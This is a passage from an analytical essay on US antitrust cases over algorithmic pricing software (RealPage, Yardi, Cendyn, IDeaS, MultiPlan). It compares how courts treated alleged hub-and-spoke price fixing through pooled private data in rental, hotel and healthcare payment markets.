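Crenshaw declined to apply the per se rule because the alleged scheme did not look like a straightforward price-fixing conspiracy. The tenants had not said when each landlord joined, and some landlords had been RealPage clients for years before 2016. The tenants also alleged no direct communication between landlords about the scheme. Clients rejected 10% to 20% of the recommendations, so they had not completely handed over their pricing, and nothing suggested that anyone could expel or punish a landlord for rejecting them. Crenshaw added that courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to new ways of doing business that economists have not yet studied. The choice was provisional and could have changed with the evidence.

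The tenants therefore had to allege harm in particular markets. They claimed that RealPage set rents for between 25% and 53% of apartments in 33 metropolitan areas. The defendants objected that courts rarely find market power when market share is below 30%. Crenshaw let the claim stand for now, noting the tenants' argument that moving is expensive and that few apartments are vacant at any one time.

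Under the rule of reason, the defendants could also argue that the software was efficient. They said it raised revenue, reduced vacancies, replaced manual research and spread out tenants' moves. Crenshaw answered that these were advantages for landlords, whereas a justification has to show some benefit to the market. The tenants had also alleged that one client, AvalonBay, used the software without its competitors' private data, which suggests that landlords could have had many of the advantages without pooling their data. But the defendants had argued efficiency only briefly, and a fuller argument about forecasting might be more persuasive.

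The choice of rule decided the students' case, because under the per se rule they would not have had to define a market. Crenshaw found their allegations of an agreement plausible for the same reason as the other tenants', and some of their landlords had allegedly accepted 98% to 99% of recommendations. But the students proposed a single national market, even though students need to live near their campus, and they alleged nothing about market power in any one college town. Their estimate that tenants had overpaid by 10.9% covered only four towns in one month of an alleged 13-year conspiracy.

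### Marketing as an invitation

A year later, in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss a similar case against ten landlords and Yardi, another provider of rent-setting software. The Department of Justice (2024) had filed a statement in the case, citing the "tremendous practical importance" of how courts treat algorithms in price fixing. According to Multifamily Dive, the defendants said that ten companies had "independently decided" to use the same product.

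Judge Robert Lasnik relied on *Interstate Circuit*, the 1939 case about the cinema manager's letter. The tenants alleged that Yardi advertised its program, RENTmaximizer, as a way to charge more than a competitive market would allow, and that existing clients publicly praised the results. Lasnik read this as an invitation, which landlords accepted by signing up and supplying private data in return for being able to raise rents without fear that competitors would undercut them. The landlords allegedly understood that the system worked only if clients shared their data and mostly adopted the recommended rents. Lasnik also found enough parallel conduct and plus factors to suggest an agreement, and quoted Crenshaw's passage on data at length.

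Yardi argued that its program did only what a landlord could do with a calculator and published rents. Judge Lasnik could not consider that argument because it contradicted the tenants' allegation that Yardi used competitors' private data. Another court later tested that allegation against the source code in *Mach v. Yardi*.

In a 2024 note to clients, *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims*, the law firm Morgan Lewis objected that the facts were unlike those of *Interstate Circuit*. The cinema manager in that case asked eight named distributors for identical terms, whereas Yardi advertised to landlords nationwide and recommended different rents to each. The landlords also did not necessarily know who else was using the program. The difference in rents matters little, because fixed prices need not match, but the landlords' knowledge of one another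 matters more. An advertisement for profitable software invites a cartel only if the reader can see that the profits depend on competitors joining, so this part of the case rests heavily on what Yardi's advertising said. Lasnik acknowledged that the defendants might show that Yardi had advertised the program differently than alleged.

### The disagreement over the per se rule

Lasnik applied the per se rule and openly disagreed with Crenshaw. Lasnik thought Crenshaw had found an agreement among the landlords plausible, then used gaps in the evidence for it as reasons to think it less harmful. In Lasnik's view, a judge deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable should assume that it exists as the plaintiffs describe it. He also considered the software's novelty irrelevant, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that the "machinery employed by a combination for price-fixing is immaterial".

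Lasnik has the stronger argument about the missing dates, which don't show how harmful an agreement was. The overrides are harder to dismiss, because they bear on what the landlords agreed to do. Lasnik described an agreement to supply data and charge the program's above-market rents, which is price fixing. Crenshaw saw an agreement to pool data for use in pricing, and courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. Much of their disagreement comes from reading two similar complaints differently.

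Morgan Lewis warned that Lasnik's broad language could expose trade associations to liability if they collect members' prices and send back averages. This risk seems limited, because members who only receive an average have not agreed to charge it.

### What ties in the provider and the landlords

Under either judge's reasoning, a provider can be part of the conspiracy without owning any apartments. RealPage allegedly collected competitors' data, used it to advise each of them, and pressed them to accept the advice. In *Duffy*, Yardi's marketing also made it the organiser. After that ruling, another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, told companies to check whether a program's advertising promises higher prices or reveals who else uses it (*Latest Ruling Relating to Pricing Software Highlights Antitrust Risks*, 2024). More careful advertising would weaken the claim that a provider had invited landlords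 into a scheme, but not the argument about pooled data, which both judges accepted. A provider's owner may also be responsible. In an order issued with the RealPage opinion, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee refused to dismiss the claims against Thoma Bravo, the private equity firm that had bought RealPage.

Landlords allegedly took part by giving the provider their data, knowing how it would be used and that competitors were doing the same. The defendants replied that landlords who signed up years apart could hardly have agreed on anything. Crenshaw cited *Interstate Circuit* and *Masonite*, under which competitors can join a scheme at different times, and noted that the student landlords renewed their licences every year. Lasnik also accepted that a conspiracy could have begun in 2011 and grown as new clients joined.

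Neither judge held that the landlords had to be bound by the recommendations for the claims to proceed. Crenshaw treated their freedom to refuse as a reason not to apply the per se rule, but not as a reason to dismiss the case. Lasnik remarked that the defendants were asking the court to assume that landlords had handed over private data and paid for advice they did not intend to use. The defendants could still win by proving that the landlords had ignored the recommendations often enough to make an agreement unlikely.

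The defendants also used the overrides to argue that particular tenants might have suffered no harm. In *Duffy*, they produced leases showing that the two named tenants had received discounts. Both judges replied that a rent below the recommended one isn't necessarily a competitive rent. If software has pushed up rents across a neighbourhood, a landlord can reject its recommendation and still charge more than the competitive rent.

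No jury has tested the claims against RealPage. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the tenants' class action ended in a settlement, which a federal court had approved by early November. In October 2026 a judge refused RealPage's request to throw out another suit, Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's justice department in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*. The District of Columbia's case against RealPage and several landlords was due before a jury on 29 March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

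## Rulings on allegations: hotel room pricing software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued separately over Cendyn's pricing software, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite results. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case in August 2025. The Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case in July 2026, and its rulings bind federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Caesars was a defendant in both cases, but the Las Vegas guests had dropped their main claim before the Ninth Circuit ruled, and the two groups described Cendyn's use of hotels' private data differently.

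### The claim the Las Vegas guests dropped

According to the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the Las Vegas guests started with two claims under Section 1. They alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy in which hotels on the Strip had agreed among themselves to license Cendyn's software and charge the prices it recommended. They also alleged that the hotels' separate licences had together raised room rates, whether or not the hotels had agreed on anything.

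The Nevada trial court dismissed both claims in May 2024. It found too little in the complaint to suggest an agreement among the hotels. Kully and Kadoura (2026), in *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, note that the guests had not alleged that the hotels shared confidential information with each other through the software.

The hotels adopted the software years apart, which also didn't help the guests' case. Caesars began using the program that became GuestRev in late 2004, Wynn in 2008 and Treasure Island by about 2010. The Cosmopolitan and the Hard Rock had it by 2014. Competitors can join a conspiracy at different times, but a software company could also gain these customers over a decade through ordinary sales.

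On appeal, the guests defended the hub-and-spoke claim in their written briefs but later abandoned it, so they no longer argued that the hotels had acted together. Judge Bea therefore assumed that the hotels had made no agreement with one another. This limits how far *Gibson* supports the view that rivals may share a pricing tool.

### Why separate licences did not restrain trade

The remaining claim concerned the licences. A licence restrains the parties a little, since a hotel that pays Cendyn can't spend the same money elsewhere. But the guests had to show a restraint in the market they had defined, hotel rooms on the Strip.

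Both sides had called the licences vertical agreements, but Bea rejected the label and compared Cendyn to a tax adviser. Cendyn also didn't compete with the hotels, so he thought each licence looked like an "ordinary sales contract". He didn't rule out that such contracts could restrain trade, and went on to examine what these licences did.

The tax adviser is a poor comparison because an adviser who serves every hotel on the Strip doesn't affect how hard they compete for guests, whereas Cendyn recommended the prices on which they compete. The label probably didn't change the result, though, because even a vertical agreement has to restrain trade before a court weighs its harms and benefits.

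Bea next considered whether the licences weakened the hotels' incentive to compete. A hotel has less reason to cut its price when it knows that its rivals won't undercut it. An agreement to follow Cendyn's recommendations would give every hotel that assurance, but a licence that each hotel buys for its own reasons does not. Bea added that this remains true even if each hotel knows that the others have bought the software.

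He illustrated the point with a market research firm hired by several hotels. If the hotels learn from it that guests want to sleep late after a night in the casino, they might all start charging for a late check-out. Guests would pay more and the hotels would know the same things about their customers, but each would still want to win guests from the others. Under a rule against sharing advisers, a hotel would have to hire a worse one, or none, if a competitor had already hired the good one.

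Economic theory supports Bea if the software calculates each hotel's best reply to its rivals. The comparison with market research is weaker for a provider that designs everyone's prices, because the wider price swings in Harrington's model hurt customers even when firms adopt the tool independently. Those customers have no claim under Bea's reasoning, since nobody agreed to cause their loss.

The licences also left the hotels free to compete. Bea contrasted the licences with contracts that restrict a firm, such as a manufacturer's minimum resale price or an exclusive dealing agreement, under which a buyer promises not to use other vendors. Cendyn's customers could buy other software and charge whatever they liked. Managers might accept most recommendations because they trusted them or because accepting was easier.

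The guests also argued, more broadly, that a court must apply the rule of reason whenever a plaintiff identifies a contract and shows that prices rose. Bea replied that a hotel that hired a painter for its dining room and then raised its room rates would have to defend those rates in court. Higher prices can be evidence of harm when an agreement restrains competition, but a firm does not harm competition by deciding on its own to charge more.

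Lastly, the guests asked the court to consider all the licences together. Bea refused, relying on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that a plaintiff can't combine separate agreements unless each has a "discrete effect" on competition. Calling the licences a "set" did not create an agreement among the hotels.

This refusal may matter more to future plaintiffs than the rest of the opinion. The harm from a shared tool can depend on how many firms use it. In Harrington's model, the provider varies its clients' prices more as more of the market adopts the tool, so examining a single licence would reveal very little. Under *Gibson*, plaintiffs who can't show an agreement among the users can't rely on the number of licences instead.

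### What the Ninth Circuit left open

Footnote 8 leaves open cases in which a provider shares its clients' confidential information. Sharing could mean that one hotel sees another's occupancy figures, or only that the program uses those figures to advise the first hotel. Bea probably had both in mind, since he wrote elsewhere in the opinion that the guests had not alleged that Cendyn "pools, shares, or uses" one hotel's information in its recommendations to another.

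In footnote 10, Bea described an agreement among hotels to follow optional advice as a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the claim the guests had given up.

Footnote 11 leaves open whether a binding delegation by one firm restrains trade, but Bea ruled out some theories. Cendyn and a single hotel can't fix prices with each other, because they don't compete, and they can't fix resale prices, because neither sells the other's products. A plaintiff challenging such a delegation would need another theory of how it restrains trade.

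The guests asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case in September 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*, and an antitrust non-profit supported them the next month. The hotels, two software companies and Blackstone, the investment firm the guests had sued over the Cosmopolitan, opposed the request. The court refused it on 11 December. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 20 April 2026. Such a refusal sets no precedent and doesn't mean the justices agreed with Bea. But it ended the Las Vegas case, because the trial court had dismissed it with prejudice, meaning the guests can't file the same claims again.

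A month after *Gibson*, a lawyer for the American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit that had filed a brief supporting the Atlantic City guests, told the Third Circuit that the hotels were using software to get around a century of precedent, Law360 reported. The casinos had argued in a March 2025 brief that there is nothing wrong with several businesses separately choosing the same service, according to Law360's *Karen Cornish-Adebiyi, et al v. Caesars Entertainment Inc, et al*. The guests, however, claimed that the hotels had not been acting separately.

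### How two courts read the Atlantic City complaint

The Atlantic City guests accused several casino-hotels of fixing room rates through Cendyn from June 2018 on. Judge Karen Williams of the federal trial court in New Jersey dismissed their complaint in September 2024, relying heavily on the Nevada trial court's decision. She noted, among other reasons, that the hotels had adopted the software over 14 years and still controlled their prices. Her main objection was that the guests had not alleged that Cendyn "pooled or otherwise commingled" the hotels' private figures. Kully and Kadoura quote her accusing the guests of going to "rather extraordinary lengths" to imply that it did without ever saying so.

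In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), Judge Theodore McKee found the allegation in the same complaint. According to the guests, the software continuously analyses each hotel's private data "along with" the same kind of data from participating competitors, uses them to form a complete picture of supply and demand, and then calculates a rate for each hotel.

The words "along with" are slightly ambiguous, because a program could process two hotels' figures on the same system and still keep them separate. But in a later paragraph the guests went further, alleging that each hotel understood that its recommended rates were based on private data that it and its co-defendants were all providing, and knew that the others understood this too.

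McKee's reading is the better one at this stage. This description would be strange for a program that kept every hotel's data separate. Williams was right that the guests never used the plainest words available, but they may have been careful because they had no access to the program. McKee thought it unfair to ask them for a detailed account of proprietary software before they could obtain documents about it.

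The guests also alleged that Cendyn told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, they would gain access to one another's real-time private data through a single algorithm, which would produce much higher prices than each could achieve alone. If the guests can prove this, it will closely resemble the invitation in *Interstate Circuit*. It is also stronger than the advertising in *Duffy*, where the landlords did not necessarily know which competitors used the program. The Atlantic City hotels allegedly learned of each other's dealings with Cendyn from publications and industry events.

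A former Cendyn vice president encouraged casino-hotels to avoid "the infamous 'race to the bottom'" when competition became fierce. The guests took the quotation from a May 2020 trade publication, when the pandemic had shut much of the industry, so it may have been advice for an emergency. But they also alleged that Cendyn had led discussions with executives, including some from the defendant hotels, about avoiding price wars.

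### Parallel conduct after 14 years of separate adoption

The hotels argued that they had not acted in parallel because they had signed up for the pricing software at different times between 2004 and 2018. They cited *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), a Third Circuit case about lenders who had allegedly conspired against a clothing company. Some lenders had refused the company credit, some had reduced its credit, and others had increased it.

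McKee answered that the lenders in *Burtch* had done different things. The Atlantic City guests based their case on the hotels' continued use of the software for pricing after all of them had it, while their room rates rose and their occupancy fell. The guests did not rely on when each hotel bought it.

The guests supported this with figures from New Jersey's gambling regulators. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. The increase in average daily rates ranged from about $15 at one hotel to about $60 at another. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. McKee found that the continued use of the software and the movement of prices were enough together, and did not decide whether either would have been enough alone.

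One defendant, the Hard Rock, did not fit the pattern. It opened in 2018, its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose. If the combined figures include it, they are harder to interpret, because a new hotel adds rooms, which can lower average occupancy and raise total revenue without any change in rates. But a new competitor would normally push the other hotels' rates down, and the guests' graphs showed those rates rising.

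McKee added that pricing software built on AI adapts to new data, so collusion could begin years after a hotel first installs it, once enough of its competitors are contributing information. This reasonably answers the argument about dates, and the court took the point from the American Antitrust Institute's brief. But it describes only what such software could do, and the guests still need evidence that Cendyn's program changed in this way. At the hearing, their lawyers said the product at issue had not been available until at least 2009 or 2010. McKee disregarded the statement because it wasn't in the complaint.

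### Empty rooms above a casino

The first plus factor the guests cited was the hotels' motive. Atlantic City's casinos had been short of cash and heavily in debt for years after the 2008 recession, and they operated in a concentrated market that was hard for newcomers to enter.

In a market with few sellers, the Third Circuit gives little weight to such a motive or to missed chances to undercut rivals, since each seller may expect the others to match any price cut. McKee accepted those precedents but thought casino-hotels were different. They had traditionally sold rooms cheaply to bring in gamblers. In the state regulator's 2017 report, casinos accounted for about 72% of the industry's revenue and rooms for 11%. An empty room therefore costs such a hotel both the room rate and whatever the guest would have lost gambling.

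Hotels with falling occupancy should therefore have cut their rates. Keeping rates high made sense only if each hotel knew that the others would do the same. McKee said this supported an inference of collusion and added that "we can think of no other explanation".

A small change to the two-hotel example shows that this last remark goes too far. Suppose every guest also spends 20 in the casino. Competing hotels now charge 20 for a room instead of 33.3, and two hotels acting as one charge 40 instead of 50. If both charge 40, each earns 3,600, including the casino's takings. A hotel that cuts its price to 25 while its rival stays at 40 earns 4,050.

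| | No casino | Guests spend 20 each in the casino |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive room price | 33.3 | 20 |
| Joint profit-maximising room price | 50 | 40 |
| Gain from undercutting the joint price once | 312.5 | 450 |
| Loss per period if a price war follows | 278 | 400 |

Casino income increases both the gain from undercutting, as McKee says, and the loss from a price war, and in this example both rise by 44%. A casino-hotel that expects retaliation therefore has as much reason to keep its price up as an ordinary hotel does. High room rates in Atlantic City could come from hotels watching each other's prices, without any agreement.

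This explanation does not easily explain the timing, because the market was already concentrated and the casinos had watched each other for years while still selling rooms cheaply until around 2018. The guests can attribute the change to the software. The hotels might answer that their business was changing. By 2019 the casinos' share of industry revenue had fallen to about 55% and the share from rooms had risen to about 19%, although higher room rates would themselves produce part of that shift. The guests need only a plausible account to survive a motion to dismiss, so this dispute does not have to be resolved at that stage.

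The remaining evidence, which the Third Circuit calls evidence of a traditional conspiracy, included the hotels' opportunities to talk at industry events, the sudden change in how they priced rooms, and, most importantly, the exchange of private data through Cendyn. McKee treated the exchange as a "facilitating practice" rather than as illegal in itself. A facilitating practice makes coordination easier and so supports an inference that firms have agreed on prices.

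McKee also doubted that a firm would often have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from its sensitive data in such circumstances. Harrington's objection, that a firm may only want good advice about its own prices, applies here as in the rent cases. But if Cendyn presented access to rivals' data as part of the product, the hotels knew they were exchanging their own data for that access.

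### Overrides, spreadsheets and a man named Bob

Both sides agreed that the Atlantic City hotels kept the final say over their prices. The hotels argued that they had therefore not delegated pricing to Cendyn. McKee replied, quoting *Masonite*, the hardboard case, that "[p]rices are fixed when they are agreed upon", whether or not the conspirators always keep to them. He conceded that a complaint might fail if the alleged conspirators routinely departed from the recommended prices.

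The guests alleged that these hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations and that Cendyn made it awkward to refuse them. They said managers needed a special override, meant only for times of "need and extreme circumstances", and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it used one. The Las Vegas guests had also mentioned override permissions, but did not explain in their complaint what a manager had to do to get one.

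The allegations about overrides are slightly hard to reconcile. A hotel that received one recommendation a day and rejected a tenth of them would override the software about 36 times a year, which seems too often if overrides are reserved for extreme circumstances. The alleged scoring is more revealing. A provider may have an innocent reason to record overrides, since they show where its forecasts are poor, but a score for each client would also help a hub see which hotels were departing from the recommendations. Cendyn's internal documents could show what the scores were for.

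The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation that supported the hotels, warned that the court's reasoning might also make it illegal for petrol stations to put the same pricing formula into Excel, or treat retailers as conspirators for buying the same market surveys. McKee took the warning seriously but thought the examples left out what the guests had alleged. Each petrol station runs its own spreadsheet, but Cendyn allegedly combined private data from all the hotels, sent the result back as prices, and gave each hotel confidence that the others would not undercut it.

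The distinction is sound, and it depends on both allegations. If a spreadsheet company pooled its customers' sales figures, its role would be closer to Cendyn's alleged role, but its customers would still need some reason to expect one another to follow the resulting prices.

McKee ended with a question that Maureen Ohlhausen posed in 2017, when she was acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. She asked whether a man named Bob may collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge. If Bob may not, she said, an algorithm probably may not either. The comparison helps clarify the provider's position, because Bob can be responsible for what happens in that market without selling anything there. McKee also thought it did not matter whether the software was called a hub, an intermediary or a conduit, so long as the guests plausibly alleged that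 it helped hotels carry out an agreement among themselves.

The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal for both Cendyn and the hotels. McKee described price fixing between competitors as a standard example of a per se violation and did not apply the rule of reason. He made no finding about how the software works.

### How far the two appeals courts disagree

Lawyers who advise companies disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) sees a split between the courts in nearly identical cases. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, describe a potential conflict that could bring the issue before the Supreme Court. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the decisions are largely reconcilable because the guests made different claims and alleged different facts.

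Arnold & Porter are right that the two rulings are legally consistent. The Ninth Circuit held that separate licences don't violate Section 1 when the hotels have not agreed with one another, while the Third Circuit held that the guests had plausibly alleged such an agreement. Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) likewise stresses that the licences were the only question before the Ninth Circuit. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* calls the later ruling the first by an appeals court to squarely address what a hub-and-spoke complaint about pricing software must contain.

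The courts even agree that hotels' freedom to override the software's prices does not rule out price fixing. Bea wrote that hotels could fix prices by agreeing to follow optional advice, and McKee allowed a claim of that kind to proceed. The Third Circuit also did not say that a plaintiff could win by combining the hotels' separate software licences.

The Third Circuit's decision conflicts more sharply with the Nevada trial court's, which rejected the Las Vegas guests' hub-and-spoke claim. Williams had followed the Nevada court's reasoning in New Jersey. The Ninth Circuit never reviewed that part of the Nevada decision because the guests dropped the claim. So no appeals court has endorsed the view that a hub-and-spoke claim against Cendyn's customers is implausible, and the Third Circuit has now rejected that view on a fuller set of allegations.

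The judges differ in how suspicious they are of the same behaviour. To Bea, a 90% acceptance rate could mean that managers trusted the software, while to McKee it supported an inference of agreement. But Bea was asking whether a licence restricted a hotel's pricing, and McKee was asking whether the hotels had a common plan. Still, a trial judge choosing between two plausible readings of a complaint might well choose differently depending on which opinion they had read.

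Kully and Kadoura think this difference in attitude will matter. In their view, courts had largely settled on asking whether plaintiffs alleged pooling of confidential data, and the Third Circuit kept that test but applied it more generously. They attribute the generosity to McKee's general scepticism about pricing algorithms, which he drew from research and not from the complaint. He faulted Williams for giving too little consideration to the "complexity and novelty" of the technology.

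The criticism is partly fair. McKee's opening pages describe how AI could help firms coordinate prices and police each other, which isn't evidence about Cendyn. He did cite one contrary finding, by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, that better forecasts can increase a firm's temptation to undercut its rivals when demand is strong. But the alleged exchange of data and the alleged sales pitch about uniform adoption would support the reversal even without the general discussion of AI.

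The most awkward difference between the cases is that the Atlantic City guests say Cendyn uses one hotel's private data to advise another, while the Las Vegas guests never alleged this about the same family of products. Neither appeals court could determine whether it is true, because both had only a complaint. If it is, the Las Vegas guests lost without making what might have been their best argument, and if it is not, the Atlantic City guests will lose their strongest evidence of an agreement.

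### The hotel chains that used IDeaS

A third group of guests sued over software from another company, IDeaS, which is owned by the software firm SAS Institute. In *Dai v. SAS Institute*, they accused Hilton, Hyatt and other large chains of using it to inflate room rates across the country. A federal trial court in California dismissed the case in two steps.

Judge Jeffrey White first dismissed SAS from the case in March 2025. A&O Shearman's *California District Court Grants Software Company’s Motion To Dismiss* (2025) reports that he found no plausible claim that SAS had joined a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Law360 reported in its headline that "powering" an algorithm was not enough. In the RealPage litigation, by contrast, the Tennessee court had kept the provider's owner, Thoma Bravo, in the case. A company further up the chain therefore may or may not be responsible for what the provider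 and its users do.

In July 2025 the California court dismissed the claims about the hotels' use of IDeaS. Law360 reported that the court held the guests had not plausibly alleged either an agreement among the chains or parallel conduct. Plaintiffs usually find parallel conduct easier to allege than an agreement, and Crenshaw, Lasnik and Kennelly had all found enough of it in their cases, as McKee later did. Parallel conduct is also harder to allege for chains across the whole country than for hotels in a single city, where guests can compare neighbouring hotels' rates and occupancy month by month.

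*Dai* came before both appeals rulings, and neither court reviewed it. A California judge would still have to follow *Gibson* on separate licences. But guests there could still bring a complaint like the one in Atlantic City, because Bea did not rule on shared confidential data or agreements to follow optional advice. Trial courts elsewhere have continued to dismiss some claims. Arnold & Porter note that an Illinois court dismissed *Segal v. Amadeus IT Group* in March 2026, four months before the Third Circuit ruled.

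### Back in New Jersey

The Third Circuit sent the Atlantic City case back to the trial court, as A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026) reported on 1 September. The guests' *Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* demands a jury trial. They have not yet proved their allegations, and McKee reminded them that they will face a higher burden at the next stage.

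The plaintiffs can now ask for evidence they could not see when they wrote the complaint. The program's code and records could show whether a change in one hotel's private bookings alters the rate that Cendyn recommends to another. The hotels' logs would show how often each hotel actually accepted the recommendations, compared with the advertised 90%. Cendyn's sales material and emails would show whether it offered the hotels a forecasting tool or a way to stop competing, and which hotels understood it as a way to stop competing.

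## Rulings on allegations: healthcare payment software

Doctors and hospitals complain that health insurers, which compete as buyers of their services, used shared software to pay them too little, much as tenants and hotel guests complain that competing sellers used such software to overcharge them. In June 2025, Judge Matthew Kennelly in Illinois let most of the doctors' and hospitals' claims against the software supplier MultiPlan and its customers go ahead. A Massachusetts judge did the same in a case against a similar company, Zelis, in March 2026. But MultiPlan has won in a California state court and in the federal appeals court in New York.

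### Paying a doctor outside the network

An American health insurer agrees on rates in advance with the many doctors and hospitals in its network, who accept a discount in return for more patients. Other doctors stay out because they find the discount too steep. Many insurers still cover part of the cost when a subscriber sees one of these doctors, but the insurer and doctor have no agreed price and settle the payment after treatment.

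Some of the companies making these payments only run the health plan for an employer that covers its staff's medical bills with its own money. The doctors have sued these companies as well as conventional insurers, and "insurer" here means either kind.

According to Kennelly, insurers used to calculate out-of-network payments from a benchmark based on what doctors in the area charged for the same service, and usually offered 80% to 90% of it. A doctor could take that money and bill the patient for the rest, which the industry calls balance billing.

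In 1998 UnitedHealth bought the two databases behind the benchmarks and merged them into a subsidiary, Ingenix. The benchmarks were lower than doctors expected, patients got larger bills, and New York's attorney general investigated. UnitedHealth settled in 2009, agreeing to shut Ingenix, pay $50 million towards an independent replacement called FAIR Health, and use FAIR Health's figures for at least five years. Aetna, Cigna and other insurers that had used Ingenix accepted similar obligations.

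As those obligations ended, the insurers moved to MultiPlan. Cigna's ended early in 2015, and Cigna signed with MultiPlan on 1 April. UnitedHealth and members of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association allegedly had contracts by about 2016, as did hundreds of other insurers by 2018. MultiPlan, which now calls itself Claritev, eventually had more than 700 such customers, including the 15 largest, and handled over 80% of out-of-network payments in 2019.

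The doctors cite the Ingenix settlements as a sign that these insurers had colluded before. But the settlements also suggest an innocent explanation for the timing, because they left several large insurers free to look for a new tool around the same time.

### How Data iSight arrives at a payment

MultiPlan's program, Data iSight, bases its figures on the doctor's cost of providing a service and the median payment for similar services. These figures tend to be lower than the old benchmarks, because those were based on what doctors charged. An insurer can set a floor or a ceiling on the result, or replace it with a multiple of the Medicare rate.

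An insurer that uses the calculated rate can also have MultiPlan negotiate with the doctor. The doctors allege that MultiPlan negotiates little. They say it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and pays only if the doctor promises not to bill the patient for more. A doctor who refuses can still seek payment from the patient and the insurer under the patient's plan. Doctors allegedly accept the first offer more than 95% of the time.

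Suppose a doctor charges $1,000 and MultiPlan offers $400. Refusing makes sense only if the doctor expects to collect more than $400 on average from the patient and the plan, after collection costs. Many doctors would take the $400 even if they thought it unfair.

MultiPlan's fee depends on how far the payment falls below the doctor's original charge, according to *MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers*, a report by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. But Harrington's result that a software provider selling to independent customers adds no markup assumed a flat fee. A software provider that earns more when doctors receive less has its own reason to push payments down, even if its customers have not agreed on anything.

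### Whether low payments are the right kind of harm

MultiPlan and the insurers first argued that the doctors had suffered no direct loss, since they could bill their patients for the shortfall. Federal judges in California had accepted this argument in three earlier cases. Kennelly thought this case was different because of the alleged ban on balance billing, under which a doctor who accepts MultiPlan's offer can't recover the shortfall from the patient. Patients who are never billed for the shortfall have no reason to sue, so if doctors couldn't sue either, no private party would.

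The defendants also said that lower payments help patients by reducing the cost of care. Kennelly answered by quoting an earlier appeals decision: "the interaction of competitive forces, not price-rigging, is what will benefit consumers". A buyers' cartel can hurt patients even when it lowers their bills, because doctors may close their practices or turn patients away. The plaintiffs gave a few examples, including two medical providers that blamed MultiPlan for their closing.

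A better argument for the defendants is that the old benchmarks were inflated and the doctors want them back. Kennelly replied that the doctors hadn't asked for the benchmarks, and that competitors can't justify fixing a price by showing that the previous price was also uncompetitive. That addresses liability, but to set damages a jury would still have to estimate what competing insurers would have paid. Doctors' charges are a poor guide, because a doctor can set a charge that no insurer has agreed to pay.

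The California court had rejected the idea that there was a price to fix. The plaintiff was a trust winding up Verity Health System, a six-hospital non-profit that went bankrupt in 2018. It alleged that MultiPlan and several insurers had fixed prices through a hub-and-spoke agreement (Fierce Healthcare, *Embattled MultiPlan scores antitrust win as California court tosses case*). The court dismissed the case on 9 August 2024 without leave to amend, according to Sheppard Mullin (2024), a law firm that represented MultiPlan.

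Phelps Dunbar's *CA Court Dismisses Health Care Antitrust Claims Over Out-of-Network "Repricing"*, also by lawyers for MultiPlan, gives the main reason for the dismissal. The court held that an out-of-network reimbursement isn't a separate product that anyone can buy, so competitors can't fix its price. The newsletter Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics says the court also found no antitrust harm, and asks how Verity could complain that the price was too low when Verity and the insurers had never agreed on one.

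Kennelly disagreed with the California court. The doctors were describing a market in which insurers buy care from doctors. This differs from the market in which patients buy insurance policies, where out-of-network cover is only one part of a policy. The defendants argued that the care goes to the patient, not the insurer. By that logic, Kennelly wrote, parents who buy a chocolate bar for a child aren't in the market for chocolate bars. He also pointed out that the California court had relied heavily on cases brought by patients.

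Kennelly's argument is the stronger one. A plumber called out in an emergency may also agree the price after the work is done, and the customer still pays a price. The harder problem is that only a patient's own insurer can pay the doctor for treatment already given, so rival insurers can't bid for it. Kennelly answered that insurers compete indirectly, because if one pays badly, doctors stop seeing its patients, and the patients move to an insurer whose cover more doctors accept. Much of the case depends on this indirect competition, because it is also why an insurer might hesitate to cut payments alone.

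### MultiPlan as a go-between

Some of the plaintiffs argued that MultiPlan competes with its own customers, which would have made each of its contracts with them a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors. MultiPlan runs a network of doctors, which it sells to insurers that want to extend their own. Kennelly found this irrelevant because the network concerns in-network care, while the alleged price fixing concerned out-of-network payments. A contract between firms that compete in one market isn't a horizontal agreement if it covers a different market in which they don't compete.

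The same argument failed in New York in *Long Island Anesthesiologists v. UnitedHealthcare*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 2026. An anaesthesia practice sued MultiPlan and UnitedHealth over payments from a plan covering about 1.2 million public employees, retirees and dependants. The plan had provided about 40% of the practice's revenue. In January 2022 the plan switched from New York's law on surprise medical bills to the federal one, and its payments to the practice fell by 80%.

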